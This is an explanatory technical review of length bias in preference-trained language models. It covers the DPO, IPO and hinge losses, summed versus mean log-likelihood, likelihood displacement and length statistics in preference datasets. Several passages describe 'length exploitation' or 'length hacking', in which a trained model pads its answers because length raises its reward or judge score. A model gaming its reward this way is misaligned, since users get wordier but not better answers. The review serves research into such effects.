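# Length Bias in Preference-Optimised Language Models and Its Link to the Log-Likelihood of Chosen Responses

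## Preference training, log-likelihood and the three questions about length

Length bias in language models is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. It matters most in preference training, the stage at which developers adjust a model using pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Models tend to write longer answers after this stage, often without writing better ones. The people or programs that labelled the pairs may have favoured long answers. The training objective may also contribute, since it uses the log-likelihood of the better answer, which depends on the answer's length.

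A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write an answer, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Preference training relies on the model's ability to also score an answer that somebody else wrote, which it does by giving a probability to each of that answer's tokens in turn.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

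A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source training library TRL, gives a very simple example in which the prompt asks what colour the sky is, the chosen response says blue and the rejected response says green. Real pairs are seldom so clear-cut, and the labels need not come from people. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Whether a person or a model chose the winner, the pair records which answer won but not why, so a rater who picked the longer answer because it was more complete leaves the same record as one who picked it because it seemed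 to have taken more effort.

To turn such records into something a model can learn from, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

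Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of preferring $y_1$. The chance rises to about 73% if the reward of $y_1$ is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change these probabilities. The rewards behave like the Elo ratings of chess players, a comparison also made in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024).

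Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in a pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Fitting means minimising

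$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. The loss is small when the reward model scores chosen responses well above rejected ones. In the last phase the language model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to maximise

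$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the supervised phase. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers, so it grows as the two models become less alike. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

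### Direct Preference Optimisation and its relatives

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact about the RLHF objective, which is that its best possible solution has a closed form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But the equation can be solved for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only differences between rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term is the same for both responses and cancels.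 What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is positive if training has made a response more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable. Each training step pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, and it pushes harder on pairs where the rejected response currently has the higher implicit reward.

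Those pushes act on shared parameters, though, and the loss constrains only the gap. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose the log-ratio inside the implicit reward is $+2$ for the chosen response and $-2$ for the rejected one. The gap is 4 and the loss for that pair is about 0.51. If the log-ratios are $-2$ and $-6$ instead, the gap and the loss are the same, but the chosen response is less probable than it was at the start. Researchers call this second pattern likelihood displacement, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it among DPO's core issues. The likelihood of chosen responses is worth tracking because two training runs with similar losses can leave it at very different levels.

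DPO belongs to a family of direct alignment algorithms, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Write $\Delta$ for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, so that the DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces this with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

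The constant $\tau$ does the job of $\beta$: the larger it is, the closer the model stays to the reference. The hinge loss comes from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, where SLiC stands for sequence likelihood calibration:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]$$

with $\delta$ a fixed margin. To this Zhao and colleagues add a second term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)$, which keeps up the likelihood of a target answer $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ taken either from the supervised data or from the best of the model's own samples; $\lambda$ is its weight.

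The losses behave differently once a pair is in the right order. DPO's loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap widens. IPO's rises again if the gap overshoots its target, and the hinge loss is flat beyond the margin. Notation also varies between papers. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, write all three losses as $h(\beta\Delta)$, with a different $h$ for each. This adds the reference model to the hinge loss, which originally had none. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give IPO a target of 1 for $\beta\Delta$, where Grinsztajn and colleagues have ½. The difference only rescales $\beta$, but the same value of $\beta$ in two papers may not be the same setting.

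### Summed and mean log-likelihood

Every one of these losses contains $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the log-likelihood of a whole response. A model writes token by token, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. This is the summed log-likelihood. Divide it by $|y|$ and the result is the mean log-likelihood.

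Suppose a model scores the five-token answer "It is blue today." as follows, in natural logarithms:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| blue | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| today | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Whole response | 0.036 | sum −3.32, mean −0.66 |

If the answer continues for five more tokens, each with probability 0.9 (ignoring the special token that ends a response), the sum drops to −3.85, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. But the mean rises to −0.39. If the five extra tokens each had probability 0.3 instead, both measures would fall, the sum to −9.34 and the mean to −0.93. An extra token can never raise the sum, but it raises the mean whenever its log-probability is above the average so far, which in this example requires a probability above roughly 0.51.

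The third quantity, the log-ratio in the implicit reward, is also a sum over tokens, but each term compares two models and may be positive or negative. A longer response can therefore have a higher or lower implicit reward.

Researchers differ on whether to sum or average log-likelihoods over tokens. Supervised fine-tuning normally averages them, as Grinsztajn and colleagues point out, while the standard preference losses use sums. Meng and colleagues train on the mean instead, arguing that it is close to the quantity that guides a model when it generates text. Dividing by length inside a training objective is known as length normalisation. The original IPO formula uses whole-response probabilities, but an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an IPO loss that averages log-likelihoods where DPO sums them. Some experiments use both versions. In *Understanding Likelihood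 Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained their DPO and IPO models on sums and their hinge models on means, then reported means for all of them, without dividing by the reference model's likelihood. The quantity they reported for DPO and IPO is therefore not the one in the loss, so a statement that "likelihood went up" needs to specify which likelihood was measured.

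### Three things called length bias

The phrase "length bias" has at least three uses in this literature, and they refer to different objects.

The term "length bias" can refer to the preference data, where chosen responses may be longer on average than rejected ones. Anyone can check this by counting tokens, without using a model. The difference is a bias only to the extent that raters would favour the longer of two equally good answers, since longer answers may have won by being more informative. That preference is much harder to establish than the difference in length.

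The term "length bias" can also apply to a scorer, which is either a reward model or a judge (often a language model) that compares answers in an evaluation. A scorer has a length bias if padding an answer raises the answer's score. The bias may come from the scorer's training data, but the scorer could also exaggerate a slight tendency in that data or acquire a bias from elsewhere. In RLHF, the reward model is a separate network, so researchers can test it on long and short answers before training a language model against it. DPO has no separate reward model, and its nearest equivalent is the implicit reward, which changes throughout training.

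The last use concerns the trained model, which writes longer answers than before. "Length exploitation" is the better name when the model does this because length raises its reward or score, and Raheja and Pochhi use the term "length hacking". Longer output alone does not establish exploitation. A model may write more because its users' questions need longer answers, or because training has made it less likely to stop.

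Meng and colleagues use "length bias" in another sense that is easy to confuse with these. They mean the arithmetic fact that longer sequences tend to have lower summed log-likelihood. This involves no preference, and on its own it counts against long responses. They raise it because, if a loss rewards the sum directly and the chosen response is longer, training has to inflate the probabilities of long text to rank that response higher.

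### Three questions about likelihood and length

Whether length is linked to the log-likelihood of chosen responses sounds like one question, but the studies that bear on it have answered three.

The response-level question is whether, among responses scored by the same model, longer ones have higher likelihood. Length and likelihood are both measured on the same response. The answer depends heavily on whether likelihood is the sum or the mean of the token log-probabilities, because the sum has a built-in bias against long responses and the mean does not.

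The checkpoint-level question is whether models or checkpoints that give the chosen responses higher likelihood also write longer outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one step of a training run. Likelihood is measured on a fixed set of responses, usually from another source, while length is measured on the outputs each checkpoint writes itself. Shi and colleagues made this comparison and reported no significant correlation between likelihood and length.

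The intervention question is whether changing how likelihood enters training causes the length of the model's outputs to change. Developers might, for instance, divide likelihood by length or add a term that helps keep the likelihood of chosen responses high. Answering the question requires at least two training runs that differ in how they use likelihood and, ideally, in nothing else.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. Suppose two checkpoints score the same two chosen responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 300. Checkpoint A gives them mean log-likelihoods of −1.0 and −0.8, and checkpoint B gives them −1.5 and −1.3. Both checkpoints give the longer response the higher mean log-likelihood. But if A's own answers average 250 tokens and B's average 350, the checkpoint that gives the chosen responses lower likelihoods writes longer answers. The relation between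 checkpoints is then the opposite of the relation within each one. This can happen because the comparison within a checkpoint uses the length of the chosen responses, while the comparison between checkpoints uses the length of the models' own answers.

Inferring causes from correlations across checkpoints is also unreliable. Likelihood displacement may deepen during training while outputs lengthen for an unrelated reason, such as long chosen responses in the data. Likelihood and output length would then be correlated across checkpoints, but keeping the likelihood from falling might not change the length. Conversely, checkpoints from several methods and settings may show no overall correlation because opposite trends cancel, even though changing the loss in any one of those runs would have changed its output length.

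Experiments that do change the loss are hard to interpret because a single edit usually alters several things. Dividing by length changes the likelihoods the trained model gives to chosen responses, but it also changes how much each pair counts in training, depending on the lengths of its two responses. If outputs then get shorter, the experiment shows that the form of the objective affects length, but not that it does so by changing the likelihood of chosen responses.

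## What the training objectives predict about length and likelihood

If a reference model gives every token a log-probability of −1 nat (the unit of natural logarithms, here a probability of about 0.37), two responses to the same prompt, of 100 and 200 tokens, have summed log-likelihoods of −100 and −200 and the same mean of −1. If preference training then raises every token's log-probability by 0.01 nat, the sums become −99 and −198, and both means become −0.99. The log-ratios in DPO's implicit reward are +1 and +2, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are 0.1 and 0.2. The longer response therefore has twice the reward, despite having a lower sum and the same mean. If training had instead lowered every token's log-probability by 0.01 nat, the rewards would be −0.1 and −0.2, and the longer response would have the lower reward.

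Several papers use this arithmetic to explain why models become wordier after DPO. Their explanations start from different quantities, and some fail when worked through to the level of the model's parameters.

### The derivative argument

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the likelihoods of the two responses. With $\Delta$ again standing for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, and $s = \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, their result is

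$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} = -\frac{\beta s}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\beta s}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to each response's likelihood is inversely proportional to that likelihood, so long responses, which have tiny likelihoods, have very large derivatives. Liu and colleagues infer that when the chosen response is longer, DPO mainly raises its likelihood, and the model learns to write at length. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly lowers its likelihood, which does not by itself make the shorter chosen response more likely. By this argument, the two cases do not cancel out, and the model becomes verbose. To counter this, their variant, LD-DPO, discounts the extra tokens of the longer response.

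Real data support the premise. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that counts tokens only up to the length of the shorter response, using UltraFeedback, a common training set of about 60,000 preference pairs. For Llama2-13B-Chat, dropping the extra tokens shifted the average log-likelihood gap by 19.66 towards the chosen response when the chosen response was longer, and by 14.01 towards the rejected response when the rejected response was longer.

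The inference, however, does not hold. If the 200-token response in the worked example is the chosen one, its derivative is $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times as large as the rejected response's. Training with that imbalance would leave the rejected response's likelihood practically unchanged, which is not how DPO behaves.

The derivation goes back to *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which took derivatives with respect to the ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead of the raw likelihoods. Both ratios equal 1 when training starts, whatever the lengths of the responses, so the derivatives start out equal in size and diverge only as training moves the ratios apart. Feng and colleagues used them to argue that DPO pushes rejected responses down faster than it pushes chosen ones up. Their conclusion doesn't depend on length, which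 enters only when raw likelihoods replace the ratios. Because the length prediction depends on this choice of variable, it is a poor guide to what training does.

### The gradient in the model's parameters

An optimiser adjusts neither likelihoods nor ratios directly. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$, so the chain rule requires multiplying each derivative above by the gradient of the likelihood, which is $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The likelihood in this product cancels the one in the denominator:

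$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta s\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) start their analysis in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* from this form. The two log-likelihood gradients have the same weight, $\beta s$, however improbable either response is.

The reciprocal-probability argument still appears in the literature. Raheja and Pochhi restate the asymmetry for derivatives with respect to the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods, but those two derivatives are equal in size. *InfoPO* (2025) attributes the fall in chosen likelihood to a gradient that becomes extremely large as the rejected likelihood approaches zero. But for a single token, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores has a norm of at most $\sqrt{2}$. Within that bound,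 an improbable token has a larger gradient than a nearly certain one.

Length still matters because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is a sum with one term per token. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that the trained and reference models are identical before the first update, so every pair has a margin of zero and $s = 1/2$. At that point, length can affect the update only through the token terms. The 200-token response would have a gradient twice as large as the 100-token one if all the token gradients pointed the same way, and about 1.4 times as large if they were unrelated. *C2PO* (2025) also observes that the size of a DPO update grows with the number of tokens, and suggests that a model may come to treat verbosity as a proxy for quality.

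How long a model's response runs depends on the probability the model gives, at each position, to the token that ends the response. Raising the probability of a 200-token chosen response makes continuing more likely at positions after the hundredth, where a 100-token rejected response has no tokens to offset the increase. If the longer response is the rejected one, the same terms appear with the opposite sign and make stopping more likely. The gradient therefore does not contain the asymmetry that Liu and colleagues describe. To a first approximation, outputs should lengthen if chosen responses are longer than rejected ones in the data, and shorten if they are not.

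*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) predicts the opposite, that standard DPO should penalise verbosity, because long responses have low summed log-likelihoods and a loss based on sums should favour short ones. For DPO, this overlooks the reference model, whose sums are just as low at the start of training. In a loss with no reference model, a long chosen response does start far behind a short rejected one, with a margin of −10 for the lengths above and $\beta = 0.1$. But the weight $s$ would then be almost 1 instead of ½, so training would push harder to raise the likelihood of the long response.

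### Adding up log-ratios

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, trace DPO's dependence on length to its implicit reward. They write each response's log-ratio as a sum over tokens and call it a sequence-level KL divergence, although strictly the divergence is the average of such sums over many responses. DPO overestimates the reward of a chosen response much longer than the rejected one, because it contributes more terms to the sum, and underestimates the reward of a shorter one. They conclude that DPO learns too much from long, plausible chosen responses and too little from short, sound ones. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) gives a similar reason for training with the mean log-ratio instead of the sum.

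The worked example shows how this could happen. If the 200-token response is chosen, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 nat gives a margin of 0.1 and reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.644, though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. The same change raises the loss to 0.744 if the 100-token response is chosen. In a dataset where most chosen responses are longer, a uniform rise in token probabilities therefore lowers the average loss.

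Lu and colleagues hold that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, but they do not address the fact that a larger margin makes the weight $s$ smaller. A margin of 0.1 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.475. Early in training, the terms from the extra tokens easily outweigh this reduction, but the weight may matter more later, when margins are large.

To test the account, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each with DPO. Its average score on five benchmarks was 49.69 before training, 50.99 after the "long" subset and 40.59 after the "short" one. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 37.89 after the "long" subset and 6.00 after the "short" one. The subsets must also differ in content, so this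 comparison alone is weak evidence that length caused the gap. But when Lu and colleagues repeated the "short" run with equal numbers of tokens sampled from both responses, the average recovered to 49.73, which differences in content cannot explain. These results show that summing over unequal lengths can damage training, but they don't show that it makes outputs longer, because the benchmarks measured accuracy.

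The direction of the bias also depends on whose responses the model is scoring. The log-ratio averages $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers. This is never negative, and each further token adds zero or more on average. The average over the reference model's answers is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. Extra length should therefore tend to raise the implicit reward of a model's own answers, but not necessarily that of the responses in the dataset. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier measurements consistent with this, in which the correlation with length was weak on preference data and substantial on the trained model's samples.

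### Annotators who reward length

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, begins with the labels. When a language model annotates the pairs, its reward $r_{\mathrm{LM}}$ usually grows with length. Malladi assumes exact proportionality, $r_{\mathrm{LM}}(x,y) = |y|\,r^\star(x,y)$, where $r^\star$ is the reward that developers actually want. Setting $r^\star$ equal to the trained model's mean log-likelihood, written $m_w$ for the chosen response and $m_l$ for the rejected one, leads to the loss

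$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_w - m_l)\big]$$

On this view, length normalisation removes a bias that the annotator introduced. Multiplying the mean log-likelihood by $|y|$ gives the summed log-likelihood, so by the same algebra a model trained on the sum would learn the annotator's preference for longer responses.

The algebra has a sign problem, though, because a mean log-likelihood is never positive, and multiplying a negative number by the length gives the longer response a lower reward. In the worked example $r^\star$ is −1 for both responses, so the annotator's rewards would be −100 and −200. For the annotator to favour length, $r^\star$ must be positive, as a log-ratio to the reference model can be. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy, admits to working backwards from length normalisation, and offers it for one situation only, not as a general rule for designing objectives.

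Malladi also expects the normalised loss to raise the chosen response's likelihood much more than an unnormalised loss would. But the normalised loss still depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, with two length-normalised losses (SimPO and an averaged form of IPO), the mean log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses fell together.

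The "infinity" of the title refers to endless strings, to which a model can assign a large share of its total probability even if each one has a minute probability. DPO's derivation assumes that the normalising sum $Z(x)$ is finite, which may not be true if reward grows with length. Suppose the reference model has a 0.5% chance of stopping after each token, so that its answers average 200 tokens, and the reward includes a fixed bonus per token. With $\beta = 0.1$, $Z(x)$ becomes infinite once the bonus reaches about 0.0005 per token, or 0.1 for a 200-token answer. The optimal model that DPO is meant to approximate then does not exist. Capping answer length makes the sum finite again, but the optimal model then favours answers close to the cap.

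### Likelihood displacement

Under likelihood displacement, the chosen response becomes less likely even as training widens the gap between it and the rejected response. In the simplest experiments in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one prompt with one-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, on average over ten runs. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. Likelihood displacement can therefore occur without any difference in length between the responses.

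In longer responses, though, length does affect how far the chosen likelihood falls. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. Yuan and colleagues show that one small DPO step changes the chosen response's log-likelihood by approximately

$$C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad C > 0$$

The likelihood of the chosen response falls if the inner product of its gradient $g_w$ and the rejected response's gradient $g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, or equivalently if the cosine of the angle between them exceeds $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. If gradient norms grow in proportion to length, a rejected response twice as long as the chosen one gives a threshold of 0.5, so the chosen likelihood falls whenever the cosine is above 0.5. If the chosen response is twice as long, the threshold is 2, which no cosine can reach, so the chosen likelihood rises. With square-root growth the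 thresholds are 0.71 and 1.41, so the chosen likelihood can still fall only when the rejected response is the longer one.

Razin and colleagues reach a similar result using the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. They sum these vectors over the chosen response to get $S_w$ and over the rejected response to get $S_l$, then compute a similarity score, $\langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's log-likelihood. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between individual embeddings are positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. If every inner product equalled $k$, the score would be $k|y_w|(|y_l| - |y_w|)$, where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens. The score would then be $+10{,}000k$ for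 a 100-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one, and $-20{,}000k$ if the lengths were swapped.

Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs. Training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the chosen log-likelihood more, while training on low-scoring subsets raised it. Among the pairs they inspected, the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs, and the chosen response was often longer in low-scoring ones. They did not vary length on its own, so this supports the prediction but does not isolate the effect of length.

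Pal and colleagues had earlier linked the fall in the chosen response's likelihood to pairs that differ by only a few edits. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Yuan and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on pairs of answers that differed in one word. The chosen answer's likelihood rose when that word was the whole answer, but fell when the same words followed it in both answers, and fell further when there were more of these shared words. On UltraFeedback, however, Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement.

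Supervised fine-tuning before DPO can also cause the likelihood of chosen responses to fall during DPO. If developers first fit the reference model to the chosen responses, those responses resemble the reference model's own answers. On such answers, the average log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model can only go down as the trained model moves away from the reference. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) makes this argument and reports that chosen responses kept a positive implicit reward when DPO started without supervised fine-tuning.

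The fall in the likelihood of chosen responses persists during training and extends beyond the training pairs. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in each of the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports lower average likelihoods for both chosen and rejected responses on test data.

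*Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that when both the chosen and rejected responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. These may lie outside the training data, and the loss does not control their length. Suppose a model has only three possible answers. The chosen and rejected answers each have 100 tokens and probability 0.3, and an unlabelled answer has 300 tokens and probability 0.4, so the average output is 180 tokens. If training changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78 respectively, the loss falls, the chosen answer becomes a third less likely, and the average output rises to 256 tokens. If the unlabelled answer had 50 tokens instead, the same change would shorten the average output from 80 tokens to 61. This shift in probability can therefore lengthen outputs while the chosen response becomes less likely, but it gives no reason to expect longer outputs.

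In the table below, the two middle columns compare responses scored by one model, and the last compares checkpoints.

| Argument | Length and summed log-likelihood | Length and mean log-likelihood | Chosen likelihood and output length across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token arithmetic | Negative | None | No prediction |
| Derivatives (Liu and colleagues) | Negative | None | Positive if chosen responses are longer |
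| Summed log-ratios (Lu and colleagues) | Negative, but positive for implicit reward if token probabilities rise | None | Positive if chosen responses are longer and their likelihood rises |
| Length-loving annotators (Malladi) | Positive, against the arithmetic | None | No prediction |
| Likelihood displacement (Razin and colleagues) | No prediction | No prediction | Either sign |

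## Length and likelihood in preference datasets

Three measures describe the lengths in a preference dataset before any training. The first is the mean length gap, the average of $|y_w| - |y_l|$ over all pairs. The second is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer, which ignores the size of the difference. The third is how often a rule that always picks the longer response agrees with the rater, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the rule tosses a coin for ties in length, its accuracy is the share plus half the proportion of ties, so the two measures are equal when there are no ties.

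The mean gap and the rule's accuracy can indicate opposite length preferences. Suppose the chosen response is 10 tokens shorter in nine pairs and 200 tokens longer in the tenth. The mean gap is +11 tokens, but the length-only rule is right in only 10% of pairs.

### Human-labelled pairs

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports response lengths for two widely used datasets with human labels. In Anthropic's helpful-harmless (HH) dataset of assistant conversations, chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit TL;DR summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps are small, but the models that Park and colleagues trained on the same data with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long.

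The more recent *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has larger length gaps in some areas. It contains over 40,000 comparisons of answers from 17 models, with three to five human annotators for each comparison. Its lengths are in characters, so only the relative gaps are comparable with the older data.

| Dataset | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Gap in standard deviations | Length-only rule (estimate) |
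|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH (tokens) | 79.6 | 75.7 | 5.2% | 0.05 | 52% |
| TL;DR (tokens) | 37.9 | 35.2 | 7.7% | 0.20 | 58% |
| HelpSteer3, general (characters) | 1,803 | 1,659 | 8.7% | 0.11 | 54% |
| HelpSteer3, science and maths | 1,785 | 1,614 | 10.6% | 0.15 | 56% |
| HelpSteer3, code | 2,285 | 1,914 | 19.4% | 0.31 | 62% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 1,130 | 1,091 | 3.6% | 0.04 | 51% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations. It assumes that lengths are normally distributed and that the two lengths in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, since both responses answer the same prompt. Under those assumptions, the rule's accuracy is $\Phi(\text{gap}/\text{SD})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimate for HH is probably too low because the response lengths are heavily skewed and their medians (57 and 51 tokens) are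 further apart than their means.

Length is also weakly related to human judgments in other datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected responses 940, and concludes that length alone cannot separate them. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), where people rated individual responses, the correlation between length and helpfulness was 0.08, so length accounted for less than 1% of the variance in ratings.

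Preference labels are noisy, so an accuracy of 55 or 60% is less trivial than it sounds. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored the pairs in five open datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model agreed with the label in only 70–80% of pairs. A rule that counts characters and gets 60% right is therefore only 10–20 percentage points below the trained reward model's agreement on those four datasets.

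None of these figures establishes that raters favour length for its own sake. The HelpSteer3 guidelines asked annotators of code to consider whether it had enough comments, which probably contributed to the large gap in that subset. Longer answers also tend to have more formatting, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for lists. Preferred responses in the general, science and code subsets contained 14–32% more list items than the others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection, when only one response was structured, for example as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

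Statistical adjustment rules out some of these alternatives. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) adjusted people's ratings for the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the response's position. Length still had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation, against 3.69 for relevance to the prompt. But a longer answer from the same model may also be more complete, which the adjustment does not account for.

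### AI-labelled and automatically built pairs

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the common "binarised" version of UltraFeedback. GPT-4 scores four answers to each prompt, all from different models, for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response, and a random one of the other three becomes the rejected response. This gives about 61,100 training pairs.

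Lu and colleagues used two subsets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs each, one in which the chosen response is longer and one in which it is shorter. If both subsets came from the binarised version, each kind of pair makes up at least 44% of the data, so the length-only rule is right for between 44% and 56% of pairs. Chosen responses could still be substantially longer on average if the length gap is larger in pairs where the chosen response is longer.

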